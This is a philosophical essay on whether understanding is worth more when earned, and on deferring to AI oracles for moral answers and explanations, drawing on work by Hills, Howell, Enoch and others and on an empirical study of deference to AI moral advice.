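It was good for Gauss to see why the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and since he saw it easily, effort can't be what made it good. So easy insight has value of its own, even if effort adds something. This holds even if we are confusing Gauss's talent with his achievement, as a defender of the effort view could say.

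Difficulty can also be pointless. Bradford accepts that washing all your clothes by hand with a washboard would be an achievement, but she thinks we seldom have reason to do it because other things matter more, including other achievements. She also points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, so the idea that difficulty is worth choosing isn't as strange as it sounds.

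Hobbies don't settle the matter, because a home baker doesn't welcome every difficulty. She would be annoyed if her oven door jammed. Similarly, if two people work out the same proof and one of them works beside a pneumatic drill, the noise makes the work harder but doesn't seem to make the understanding more valuable. The difficulties that seem to matter come from the problem itself, since a person overcomes those by thinking about it. This suggests that most of the value is in the thinking, and that difficulty is a rough sign of how much thinking was done.

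### Four routes to one theorem

The first n cubes always add up to the square of 1 + 2 + … + n. For example, 1 + 8 + 27 is 36, which is (1 + 2 + 3)². Borders of dots explain this much as they did for the odd numbers, except that each border is thicker than the last. A border two dots thick turns a single dot into a square of side 3. A border three dots thick turns that into a square of side 6, and one four dots thick makes a square of side 10.

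A border of thickness n has a corner of n × n dots and two arms. Each arm is n dots wide and as long as the side of the old square, which is 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), or n(n − 1)/2. The two arms therefore contain n²(n − 1) dots. Adding the n² dots in the corner gives n³, so each border adds one cube.

Imagine four people who come to understand this by different routes:

- Ines notices that 1, 9, 36 and 100 are all squares. After a week of failed attempts, and with no help, she thinks of the borders.
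- Tom asks an AI system for a hint. It suggests drawing 36 dots as a square and looking at what would turn it into a square of 100. He does the rest in an hour.
- Mara reads the full explanation and goes over it with a pencil until she could have written it herself.
- Leo pays for an imaginary procedure that rewires his brain overnight. He wakes up understanding the theorem.

Suppose all four can now do everything on Hills's list equally well, so they would get the same results on any unaided transfer test. Bradford's and Hurka's accounts apply fairly directly to these people, though neither discusses them.

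| Person | Achievement on Bradford's account | Achievement on Hurka's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Discovering the reason, after long effort | Discovering the reason, which took ingenuity |
| Tom | The part that was still hard after the hint | Less, if the hint contained the ingenious step |
| Mara | Following the explanation, if she found it hard | Following it, which took some skill but little ingenuity |
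| Leo | None | None |

Tom's hint was a generous one. Once somebody looks at what turns one square into the next, only the counting is left. If the system had merely suggested drawing a picture, Tom would have had to find the main idea himself. So one hint can take away nearly all of the achievement, while ten others might take away very little. (How much people learn from hints and from full answers is a separate question, which researchers have tested in trials.)

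Mara's case matters most in practice, because nearly everyone is in her position about nearly everything. Hardly anyone discovered calculus or natural selection for themselves. If earning understanding required discovery, almost all human understanding would be unearned, including most of what professional mathematicians have, and an AI oracle could do little further harm. Bradford's account avoids this result. She counts learning to drive as an achievement, although learners don't invent driving. Mara can likewise earn her understanding by working hard at someone else's explanation.

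But then the better the explanation is, the less Mara achieves. A teacher who makes the theorem obvious in one minute leaves the class with almost nothing to achieve. A teacher might have a good reason to explain less, perhaps because pupils remember what they work out, but it would be perverse to explain badly just to make it harder for them. Lessing himself doesn't seem to have minded such help. He writes in *Education of the Human Race* (1780) that education gives people nothing they couldn't have got from themselves, and only gives it to them faster and more easily. Mara can use the time she saves on something harder, so a good explanation may deprive her of one achievement and make another possible.

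### What Leo is missing

Leo took the helicopter. If anyone achieved something, it was the engineers. But is there anything wrong with the understanding that he now has?

A woman who grew up speaking French and a man who learned it in his fifties may speak it equally well. He achieved something she didn't, because she picked it up as a small child, without any struggle she could remember. But nobody thinks her French is worth less because of this, or that she has less reason to be glad of it. The man's achievement is part of his life, not a quality of his French. The same seems true of Ines and Leo, as Whiting's objection to Pritchard would suggest.

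Leo can justify his belief in this theorem even though he can't say where it came from. He can draw the dots and see that the borders work, and from then on he has the same grounds as Ines. It would be different if the procedure had given him an understanding of why a medieval kingdom collapsed. He would find the explanation convincing and could apply it to other kingdoms, but he would remember no document that supported it. Until he found out what the evidence was, he would be relying on the engineers for the facts.

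In *Die Erziehung des Menschengeschlechts*, the same work of 1780, Lessing supposes that the first human being started with the concept of a single God. He says this concept couldn't have stayed pure for long, because the man had received it rather than acquired it. Once people began to reason about it, they divided the one God into many. This fear resembles Locke's point about fairy money, and it is reasonable when a belief arrives without its reasons. Leo's procedure included the reasons, or at least everything he needs to reconstruct them, so he should be no more likely than Ines to lose his understanding of the theorem.

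In real life, Ines and Leo would probably not have equal abilities. During her week of failure, Ines would have tried algebra that led nowhere, noticed a few other patterns, and learned something about how she behaves when she is stuck, all of which she would bring to the next problem. We can suppose that Leo received the same benefits, but then the engineers had to install far more than an understanding of one theorem. These extra lessons are probably the best practical reason to prefer the slow route, but they don't show that understanding is worth more because it was earned.

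In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined something close to Leo's procedure, a machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He remarked in a footnote that using it can seem like cheating. But he thought that someone who used it once would still face obstacles from their new starting point, and that it isn't clear this starting point is any less earned than one that came from good genes and a happy childhood. Using it without limit would be worse, because nothing would be left to strive against. This seems right about Leo too. He loses very little by having one theorem installed, but if he has everything installed, he may understand more than anyone alive and still have no intellectual achievements.

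### Solving a problem when anyone can ask for the answer

Now suppose Ines knew on the first day that she could ask an AI oracle and have the explanation in seconds, but she didn't ask. Was her week worth less?

On both accounts of achievement, the process was as good as before, because Ines put in the same effort and ingenuity. Only the value of the product has changed. Bradford says that an achievement is more valuable when its product is valuable too, as with a cure for cancer. If Ines had been the only person who could explain the theorem, she would have given other people something they lacked, but with an oracle available, they could have had the explanation anyway.

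This makes her week a game in Suits's sense, since she had a goal and refused the easiest way of reaching it. Hurka (2019) accepts that people in a utopia would pursue most of their ends by needlessly difficult means, such as building houses by carpentry and bricklaying because it takes skill. Ines chose the problem partly because it was difficult, which he counts as a further good. His view has the slightly odd consequence that a researcher who only wanted the result would miss that good.

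Suits was less optimistic about how people would take this. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines a utopia in which everything worth knowing is known, but some people still do science, much as people do crosswords without turning to the solutions. He suspects that many of them couldn't bear to think of their lives as games and would begin to tell each other that long-solved problems still needed solving.

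People who can get answers from an AI oracle might have better lives than they fear. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), thinks that much of the value of struggling in games comes from experiencing one's own activity, for example its elegance. Hurka (2022) agrees that such experiences are worth having but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. Nguyen's reply, *Defending Games*, allows for several values in the struggle against obstacles, including achievement, aesthetic experience and education. A student who solves a textbook exercise without looking in the back of the book can have all of these, even though someone else already has the answer.

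Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same question in the blog post "Joy in Discovery" (2008). He has more fun working things out than reading about them, and thinks that is how it should be. But he doesn't see why a discovery should be worth less because somebody else already knows the answer. His charitable explanation for why people value it less is that they don't struggle for months with a problem when they can look up the solution in a library. The long struggle gives the discoverer an understanding that includes all the clues she studied, which someone who just hears the answer doesn't get.

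If he is right, the availability of an answer doesn't make Ines's week of work less valuable once she has done it. The danger is that she won't do it. Yudkowsky's later series on "Fun Theory" (2008 to 2009) makes fun of the idea that removing effort always helps. In "High Challenge" he imagines programmers who make computer games easier and easier, until the player stares at a screen showing "YOU WIN". He was also uneasy about futures in which superhuman minds do everything important and people look on. This is compatible with his view of discovery, because someone can be indifferent to whether others know the answer and still want human efforts to affect how things turn out.

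Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, a world whose technology is close to the limits of what is physically possible. Machines would do all the work, and Bostrom points out that exercise and learning, which people often assume would fill their time instead, would lose their practical purpose as well. Drugs or tiny machines could keep people fit, and direct changes to the brain could give them knowledge and skills, so everyone could do what Leo did. People could still study because they enjoyed it, or set themselves goals that by definition they could only reach by their own efforts, but they would no longer have to study in order to understand.

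Bostrom's case differs from that of Ines and the oracle because Leo's procedure makes the *understanding* available, while the oracle makes the *answer* available. A query tells Ines whether the cubes always add up to a square, but it can't guarantee that she sees why. If she wants to see why, she still has some work to do, even with an excellent explanation in front of her. Her effort is therefore an ordinary means to an understanding she doesn't have yet, as well as a game.

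An answer can help with that work. In *The Education of the Human Race*, Lessing compares revealed religious truths to a total that an arithmetic teacher announces in advance to guide the pupils. If they were content with the total, he says, they would never learn to calculate. Ines might have avoided some of her failed attempts by asking only whether the pattern continued and then looking for the reason herself. She would have needed some restraint to stop there, when one more question would have given her the full explanation. On Bradford's view, that restraint is an exercise of the will and might make her success a slightly greater achievement, though the difficulty of holding back seems more like the noise of the drill than the difficulty of the theorem.

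## Moral understanding and being told what is right: the debate since 2001

Nobody would blame Ines if she gave up on the cubes and asked the oracle. She might miss an achievement, but it isn't odd to take a reliable source's word for a theorem. Moral questions seem different. Suppose Karl asks an AI oracle when the last train leaves and whether it is wrong to eat meat. It outputs "22:40" and "yes", and he believes both answers. He catches his train and never eats meat again, but if anyone asks why he doesn't eat meat, the only reason he can give is that the oracle said it was wrong.

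Many people would find the second belief strange, including some who think it is true, partly because a train time has no deep reason behind it for Karl to miss. A fairer comparison would be a physics question, such as whether black holes slowly evaporate. Most people who believe this have no idea why it happens, and nobody thinks less of them for it. So the trouble can't just be that Karl lacks the reasons.

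It also matters which part of the question Karl does not answer himself. If he had asked only whether fish feel pain, and then decided for himself whether to eat them, few people would object. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) reserves the term *pure moral testimony* for a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She asks how trusting such a claim could be even peculiar when Karl could gain knowledge by doing so.

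### Why moral knowledge might not be enough

Philip Nickel proposed an answer in 2001, which Kenneth Boyd quotes in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. Nickel thought that people should follow morality by recognizing for themselves what it requires, so anyone who acts on a moral claim has to understand it. They should be able to give the reasons for it, apply it in suitable circumstances and connect it with their other beliefs. Karl can do very little of this with his belief about meat.

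Robert Hopkins (2007) distinguished between getting moral knowledge from testimony and being entitled to use it. He saw nothing in the general theory of knowledge to stop Karl from learning through testimony that eating meat is wrong. But he thought a further norm forbids Karl to rely on that knowledge, because people ought to grasp the reasons for their moral beliefs themselves. Similarly, a juror who overhears that the defendant has confessed may well know that he is guilty, but she is not allowed to use that knowledge to reach a verdict.

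In papers published in 2009 and 2011, Sarah McGrath argued that the oddness of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists, who think that there are objective moral facts. Her reasoning, quoted by Sliwa (2012) in *In defense of moral testimony*, is that we readily defer to experts about deep and unobvious facts of nature. If there are such moral facts too, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring about geography. If it still seems odd, perhaps there are no such moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the contrast between moral and ordinary deference with Luc, who believes that Tartu is in Estonia purely because a geography expert told him so.

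But the oddness of moral deference is awkward for some of the realists' opponents too. As Sliwa points out, emotivists can easily explain why it is strange to take over someone's moral opinion, since they think moral judgements only express feelings. They have more trouble explaining how people can disagree about morality. Allan Gibbard's more sophisticated theory handles disagreement better, but he expressly allows people to rely on others for their moral norms, so he can't easily explain the oddness. Realists need a reason to be wary of moral deference that doesn't depend on denying that there are moral facts.

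### From moral understanding to morally worthy action

Hills offered such a reason in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). We can set out her argument in steps:

1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the right reasons.
2. The right reasons are the ones that make the action right.
3. Someone who acts on pure moral testimony does so because a source said the action was right.
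4. The fact that a source said so is not what makes the action right.
5. So an action that rests on pure moral testimony lacks moral worth, even if it is right.
6. A person with moral understanding grasps the reasons that make an action right, and can act for those reasons.
7. Testimony usually can't convey this understanding, because it consists of abilities that take practice.
8. So adults have strong reasons to develop their own moral understanding and use it, instead of deferring.

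In Kant's example, one shopkeeper gives correct change out of duty and another out of self-interest, and only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told her it was right. Her motives may be decent, but she acts on what she was told rather than on the fact that the money belongs to the customer. She may also not know what to do when a customer overpays by mistake and walks out, since nobody told her about that.

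Julia Markovits objects to the fourth step. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, I seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this would blur the difference between the doctor, who responds to what the drug does, and the patient, who responds to the doctor. Markovits could answer that doctor and patient differ in expertise, and that a patient who sensibly trusts her doctor doesn't deserve less credit.

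The last step is more doubtful, because it moves from an ideal to advice for people who fall short of it. In 2009 Hills called it "unacceptable" for a mature adult to refuse to think moral questions through, although she allowed for exceptions. In a milder 2013 article, she compares moral deference to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Similarly, some people should practise making their own moral judgements, perhaps with advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. On this view, deference is less than ideal but often acceptable.

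### Google Morals

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He thinks something would be less than ideal about people who simply deferred to the app, even if we knew it was reliable. He finds the flaw in the person, not in the act of deferring, which is often the right thing to do. For example, children have to defer, and sociopaths often should.

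He also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Someone who asks a priest whether to lie to her parents about how well they raised her may only want help weighing two values she already holds, honesty and respect for her parents. Asking the priest which values to have is more troubling.

Howell rejects several explanations of what is wrong with moral deference, including that moral experts are hard to identify. He imagines a man with amnesia. If the man discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably trust his former self. But if he has also forgotten his values, it seems problematic for him to believe that abortion is wrong just because he once did. He has no special reason to think his former self was lying or incompetent, so distrust can't explain the difference.

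Loss of autonomy doesn't explain it either, because a person can freely choose whether to consult the app and whether to act on its answer. Howell also doesn't accept that people who defer must act for the wrong reasons. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which Howell thinks is the right reason. Hills could reply that the right reason is what makes lying wrong, not the fact that it is wrong. Perhaps lying is wrong because of what it does to the person who hears the lie, and Sally may not know this.

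Another explanation is that every moral agent has the job of working out right and wrong, as a physicist has the job of working out physics. But a physicist who found the work beyond him could resign, and nobody would complain. Howell imagines Gary, who doubts his own moral judgement and looks up the answer to every moral question. Gary can say that he never applied to be a moral thinker and that he quits, but we don't excuse him as readily, and the analogy with a job doesn't explain why.

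Howell takes Hills's explanation more seriously but thinks it is incomplete. He describes four people to show that understanding and what he is looking for do not always occur together.

| Person | Where the moral beliefs come from | Understands why? | Has feelings and intuitions to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | He can defend two rival theories equally well and asks the app which is true | Yes | Not reliably |
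| Urkel | He has no moral intuitions, asks the app for basic premises and works out the rest | Yes, apart from the premises | No |
| Alastair | He reasons from his own intuitions but makes a subtle mistake | No, because his conclusion is false | Yes |
| Ursula | She reliably sees and does the right thing but can't explain it | No | Yes |

Howell thinks Alastair and Ursula have something good that Sam and Urkel lack, and that it is a matter of virtue. A generous person has generous beliefs, but she also tends to give, feels good about giving and sees without much thought when she should give. These features support each other, and a belief taken from the app comes without the rest. Howell compares this to accepting on an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera while being bored by it. Similarly, Karl may know that eating meat is wrong but feel nothing about the animals.

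Needing to ask can also reveal a flaw that was already there. If I have to ask whether suffering is bad, something is probably missing in how I react to suffering, whereas if I have to ask how to get from New York to Boston, I only lack information. Howell still thinks Ursula falls short of complete virtue because she lacks understanding, which would help her with unfamiliar cases and with teaching her children.

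Hills replies that other moral beliefs can be just as isolated. Someone might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else they believe or feel. And trusting a reliable source could be a first step towards virtue, with the feelings and connections coming later. This seems right about Karl. After a year without meat he may start to notice things about farms that he used to ignore. But if Howell is right, an oracle that explained its moral answers perfectly could still leave its users in Sam's position, able to defend a view that doesn't move them.

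### The case for deferring

Sliwa argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. The examples that make it look bad are unusual. In one, a man watches a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child. This is disturbing because he didn't already know the answer, and it would be just as disturbing if he had worked it out on paper himself.

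Her own examples are more ordinary. A couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. A schoolgirl wonders whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, so she asks someone outside the group. Both have good reason to trust someone else's judgement over their own, because the couple would benefit from one of the answers and the schoolgirl doesn't want to think badly of her friends. People can know about a bias without knowing how much to correct for it.

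Some people are also better than others at seeing certain moral facts, much as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray. In 1999, Karen Jones gave the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks that when the women he knows judge that a man is sexist, and Peter can't see why, he should believe them. Following their judgement may eventually help him recognise sexism himself.

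Sliwa explains the case of eating meat partly by saying that the question is controversial, so one friend's word shouldn't settle it. This is plausible for a friend, but less so for an oracle that we know to be better than any human at moral questions, since disagreement among humans would be a poor reason to doubt it. If Karl's belief still seems odd, controversy can't be the full explanation.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, went further and argued that deferring is sometimes a duty. *Moral Deference* summarises the argument as follows. People are morally obliged to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. If a moral expert is more likely to be right than I am, I may therefore have to defer, and deferring can even be admirable.

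An example shows how strong this point is. Suppose an intensive-care doctor must decide for each of 100 patients whether to continue treatment. Her own judgement would be morally right in 80 cases, and an AI oracle's would be right in 99. If she deferred to the oracle, she would wrong one patient instead of 20.

Consulting the oracle wouldn't help her if she overruled it whenever she still disagreed, because she would make the same choices she would have made alone. If there are only two options each time, she and the oracle disagree in 19 cases if its one mistake is also one of hers, and in 21 if it isn't. She is right in at most one of those cases. Her moral understanding may be valuable, but it would be hard to tell the other patients that she wronged them in order to exercise it.

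The weak point in this example is the figure of 99, because answers to contested moral questions can't be tested the way a bridge can be tested by seeing whether it stands. Howell suggests that people could check a source on moral questions they can judge, and then trust it on others. That gives some evidence, though the hard questions may be hard because the usual reasoning fails there. If the oracle would get only 75 choices right, the doctor wrongs five more people by deferring.

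Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, and he explains it in terms of emotions. Good people care about the particular things that make actions right or wrong, such as the child's fear or the animal's pain. Someone who knows only that an expert calls an action wrong can care about avoiding wrongdoing in general, but can't care about what makes this action wrong, because they don't know what that is. *Moral Deference* extends the point to all opaque evidence in morality. We would be just as uneasy about a brain scan that somehow predicted which actions were wrong. On this view, the doctor should defer and regret having to. *A plea for moral deference* (Sreenivasan 2023) also defends the practice and calls philosophers' scepticism about it "overblown".

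### Accepting the answer and still looking for the reason

One can agree with Hills about the value of moral understanding and with Enoch about what the doctor should do. If Karl doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong, he has no understanding of why it is wrong, so the oracle's answer can't take any away from him. It may even help him find the reason, as a bare answer can in arithmetic. If he already understood, a reliable answer could protect him from being talked out of what he understood. He shouldn't settle for knowledge without understanding, but this gives him no reason to refuse the knowledge.

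The same holds for the doctor. Suppose the oracle gives reasons, and she comes to see for herself why it was right in 12 of the cases she would have got wrong. She can defer in the rest and still understand those 12. The conflict between deferring and understanding is about time and motivation, because someone who has the answer may never get round to looking for the reason.

In a 2018 paper, Laura Callahan defended the explanation from understanding by arguing that fully understanding why something is wrong involves feeling and motivation as well as intellectual abilities. On her view, Howell's examples support the explanation. Urkel doesn't fully understand why cruelty is wrong if it doesn't move him, and Ursula has part of the understanding that the six abilities leave out. This is an attractive way to combine the two views, but it makes understanding so broad that it includes much of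 what Howell calls virtue.

Boyd agrees that morally worthy action requires understanding, but he thinks testimony can be a source of it. In his view, people think otherwise because they assume that hearers contribute almost nothing. He calls testimony *cooperative* when the hearer's existing beliefs play a significant part in forming the new one. For example, the oracle might remind Karl that he thinks it wrong to hurt a dog for fun, and add that pigs suffer in much the same way. Karl would have to connect the two, so his new belief would rest partly on his own thinking. If Boyd is right, Karl's mistake was to ask the oracle for a yes or no. Boyd leaves open whether pure deference in moral matters is objectionable.

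### What people do with moral advice from a machine

An oracle that gives reasons helps only if people use them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether they do in three studies of British adults. The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to honour an agreement to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote four sentences of advice in favour of either the selfish or the altruistic option. Participants gave their own view on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

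In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher somewhat more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

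The second study had 490 participants, who answered a dilemma before and after using a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give some of them useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible advice about their dilemma, either for or against the selfish option. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points.

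Every group received advice, so some of that may be people failing to put the slider back in the same place. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the advice influenced them. Among people who had used the good version, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards selfishness, and altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way. People who had seen the absurd advice rated the chatbot far lower, but the researchers found no sign that the final advice influenced them less.

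These results might mean that people were judging the reasons and ignoring the source, which Hills would welcome. The third study tested this with 663 people, who all received selfish advice after using the good version. One group got the usual reasons. Another got a recommendation without reasons, padded with a neutral description of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

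Advice with good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than advice with no reasons. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, a shift of about 8 points towards selfishness. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, towards altruism. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. However, participants who read good reasons were more likely than the others to report that the reasons had made them rethink.

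The result has limits. The padded recommendation for the laptop mentioned the $300 offer, the main reason to break the promise, so that group was also given a reason. The study might also have missed a small advantage for good reasons. The bare recommendation moved people by about 7 points, so if the two groups were of similar size, good reasons must have moved them by about 10. Reasons may also matter more when they are less obvious than an extra hundred dollars. However, in a separate study that Landes and colleagues cite, Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found that justifications made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

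None of these experiments tested what participants understood afterwards. But they suggest that an oracle that explains its answers won't automatically turn deference into understanding, because people can take an answer on the system's word even when it comes with an explanation.

### Moral deskilling and advisers that ask questions

In 2015 Shannon Vallor described a longer-term risk that she called *moral deskilling*. People learn to notice what matters in a situation by practising, so they may lose the skill if machines do it for them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, compare this to how people lose their sense of direction when they always use satellite navigation. Losing one skill can be worth it if people gain a more useful one, but Vallor doesn't think this applies to moral skills. She says we would be "diminished as creatures" if we couldn't act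 justly or compassionately without help from machines.

Landes, Francis and Everett didn't follow people over time, so they can't show whether moral deskilling happens. If it does, it would strengthen Enoch's argument, but by making people's own judgment worse. If, after ten years of deferring, the doctor would get only 70 of 100 choices right by herself, the gap between her and the oracle would have grown from 19 to 29, giving her even more reason to defer. She would also be worse off if the system failed or someone tampered with it.

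Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer advisers that work by *inspiration* rather than authority. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on him. If he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself, and he need not be trustworthy. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour the Socratic advisers that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, which question users instead of telling them what to do. Such a system might ask Karl whether he would hurt a dog because he liked the taste, and what he thinks the difference is. It wouldn't need to be a moral expert, because Karl would rely on his own judgement of the answers.

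The drawback is that a system that chooses the questions could lead its users to almost any conclusion while they believed they had reached it themselves. The boy in the *Meno* mostly agreed with whatever Socrates suggested. Good questions also may not be enough when the stakes are high. If they raised the doctor's score from 80 to 88, she would still wrong 12 patients, compared with one if she deferred. An adviser could question her first and give its own verdict before she acts, but if she behaves like the people in the third study, she may just wait for the verdict.

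## Whether understanding can be passed on by explanation: the debate since 2008

Hills's case against moral deference depends on the claim that testimony usually can't convey understanding. She and others have made the same claim about other subjects. If they are right, an AI oracle could explain every answer and its users would still have to get their understanding some other way.

In a passage from *On Epistemology* (2008) that Kenneth Boyd quotes in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Linda Zagzebski says that a careful person can gain knowledge by taking someone's word, but nobody can give another person understanding that way. She says the most a good teacher can do is "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student comes to understand. Hills wrote in 2009 that understanding why something is true cannot be related to testimony in the same way as knowing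 why it is true. Pritchard's story about the boy who learns that faulty wiring burned the house down has become the standard illustration of this view, though Pritchard didn't argue for it directly.

Hazlett calls this view testimonial understanding pessimism, or *pessimism* for short. Pessimists claim only that understanding can't pass from speaker to hearer in the way that knowledge can, so they can agree that people learn a great deal from explanations. They think an explanation is at best an *indirect source* of understanding, one that supplies materials the hearer must put together. But they think testimony can be a *direct source* of knowledge. If somebody tells Karl the date of a battle, he knows it as soon as he takes in the sentence and reasonably believes it.

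### One question at four levels of telling

How much the hearer has to do depends on how much the speaker says. Suppose Karl spends a day at the seaside, notices that the tide comes in twice, and asks an oracle about it.

| Level of telling | What the oracle supplies | What Karl must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "High tides here come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart." | Take in the sentence and trust the source |
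| Answer with its cause | The same, plus "because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side" | Also work out how this cause could have this effect |
| Full explanation | The steps that lead from the cause to the effect | Follow each step and see how they combine |
| Exchange with corrections | The steps, questions about new cases, and replies to Karl's own mistakes | Commit himself to answers and give up whichever belief led him astray |

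Karl would probably find the second reply puzzling. If the moon pulls harder on the near side, the water should pile up there, and a beach should pass through the pile once a day.

The full explanation deals with this. The moon is about 60 Earth radii from the centre of the Earth, so it is about 59 from the sea directly below it and 61 from the sea on the far side. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Compared with its pull at the Earth's centre, the moon therefore pulls about 3.4% harder on the near sea and 3.3% less hard on the far sea. Now, the Earth is always falling towards the moon, although it also moves sideways and so never gets there. The near sea falls slightly faster than the Earth as a whole, and the far sea lags slightly behind. The water bulges on both sides, and as the Earth turns, the beach passes through both bulges. (They come a little more than 12 hours apart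 because the moon moves along its orbit in the meantime.)

Karl follows all of this and feels he has understood it. The oracle then tells him that the sun pulls on the Earth nearly 180 times as hard as the moon does, and asks which of them raises the bigger tide. Karl says the sun, by a long way, but the sun's tide is less than half the size of the moon's.

Karl has accepted every step but still thinks of a tide as water that something lifts. Suppose that instead of correcting him, the oracle asks what the sea would do if the sun pulled equally hard on every part of the Earth. Karl sees that everything would fall together and nothing would bulge, so the size of a tide must depend on how much the pull varies from one side of the Earth to the other. The sun is about 390 times as far away as the moon, so its pull on the near sea is less than 0.01% stronger than at the Earth's centre. The sun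 pulls about 180 times as hard as the moon, but 180 times that small difference is still less than half of the moon's 3.4%.

Malfatti's model in *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019) explains why the last level can succeed where the others fail. On her view, a person understands a fact when it fits into the web of their other beliefs. It may fail to fit because those beliefs would not have led them to expect it, because it contradicts one of them, or because it is connected to none of them. More information often solves the first and third problems. A contradiction is harder to resolve because the person has to give up a belief and may not know which one.

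In one of her examples, you learn that a friend is in hospital because she tried to kill herself. That explains why she is there, but it puzzles you because you had always thought of her as happy. When you find out that she had been taking antidepressants, you see which of your beliefs was wrong. Conversation can also show this to someone who doesn't realise that their beliefs conflict. The full explanation of the tides did not change Karl's idea about lifting, and he found the conflict only when he had to make a prediction.

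### Effort, trust and grasp

In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) identifies three arguments for pessimism, concerning effort, trust and grasp. She thinks all three can be resisted.

According to the effort argument, gaining understanding takes more mental work than gaining knowledge from testimony. If the hearer does most of this work, it seems odd to say that the speaker passed the understanding on. Critics usually reply that pessimists have chosen convenient examples. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, recalls waiting on a London platform when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late without having to think hard about it.

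Knowledge, though, can be hard to take in. Grimm's example is the sentence "phonemes can take variant allophones". It is true, but most people would need to learn some linguistics before they could believe it rather than merely repeat it. In a passage Tanigawa quotes, Malfatti says the effort argument looks convincing because it compares easy knowledge with hard understanding.

A pessimist might answer that understanding why a train is late hardly counts. Grimm replies that slight understanding is still understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. Boyd makes a stronger point, that what is easy depends on the person. A physics student who knows how bodies fall in uneven gravity but has never thought about the sea might need only the second reply in the table. She can "slot in" the new information, as Boyd puts it, among connections she has already grasped, and what she gains isn't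 trivial. If ease disqualified it, people would gain less new understanding in their field as they became more expert, which is absurd.

This is enough to defeat the effort argument as a general claim, but it is less reassuring about AI oracles. Boyd accepts that when something is difficult for a person, testimony may provide only the groundwork. An oracle's most important answers might be difficult for everyone, including the experts. The physics student also had to make an effort to build those connections years before the explanation, and someone who had always relied on an oracle might never have made that effort.

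According to the trust argument, understanding is incompatible with the kind of trust involved in taking someone's word. When Karl trusts the oracle, the argument goes, he relies on it to have the reasons. To understand, he has to see the reasons himself, and once he sees them he no longer needs trust. So his understanding never rests on testimony.

That is roughly right for the odd numbers, because the dots contain everything Ruth needs. (Hazlett treats mathematical understanding separately.) It isn't right for the tides. Karl can see for himself that an uneven pull would stretch the sea in both directions, but he has only the oracle's word for how far away the moon is and how gravity weakens. Hazlett lists three signs that somebody holds an attitude based on testimony: they would give it up if the source turned out not to be credible, they may refer anyone who asks for evidence to the source,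 and they may blame the source if it was wrong. All three can apply to Karl's explanation of the tides, at least if we can blame a machine for anything.

So trust and understanding are compatible. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He strengthens one of the arguments that Malfatti criticised, shows that the stronger version fails too, and infers that if understanding can't be transmitted, the nature of trust is not the reason. He also argues that understanding can be transmitted, though he thinks a puzzle remains. A pessimist can still point out that Karl takes a set of facts on trust, but the part he sees for himself makes this understanding and not just knowledge.

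The best case for pessimism concerns grasp. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy whom Grimm quotes, observed in 1987 that every schoolboy can tell the difference between knowing that certain statements prove a theorem and seeing how they hang together. He wrote that seeing this "is something one can only do for oneself."

Hazlett answers that nobody can believe something for you either, yet knowledge passes from person to person. And the fact that testimony can't transmit everything a thing requires doesn't show that it can't transmit the thing itself. For example, a person needs the concept of a phoneme to know anything about phonemes. One sentence won't give them that concept, but anyone who already has it can learn from the sentence.

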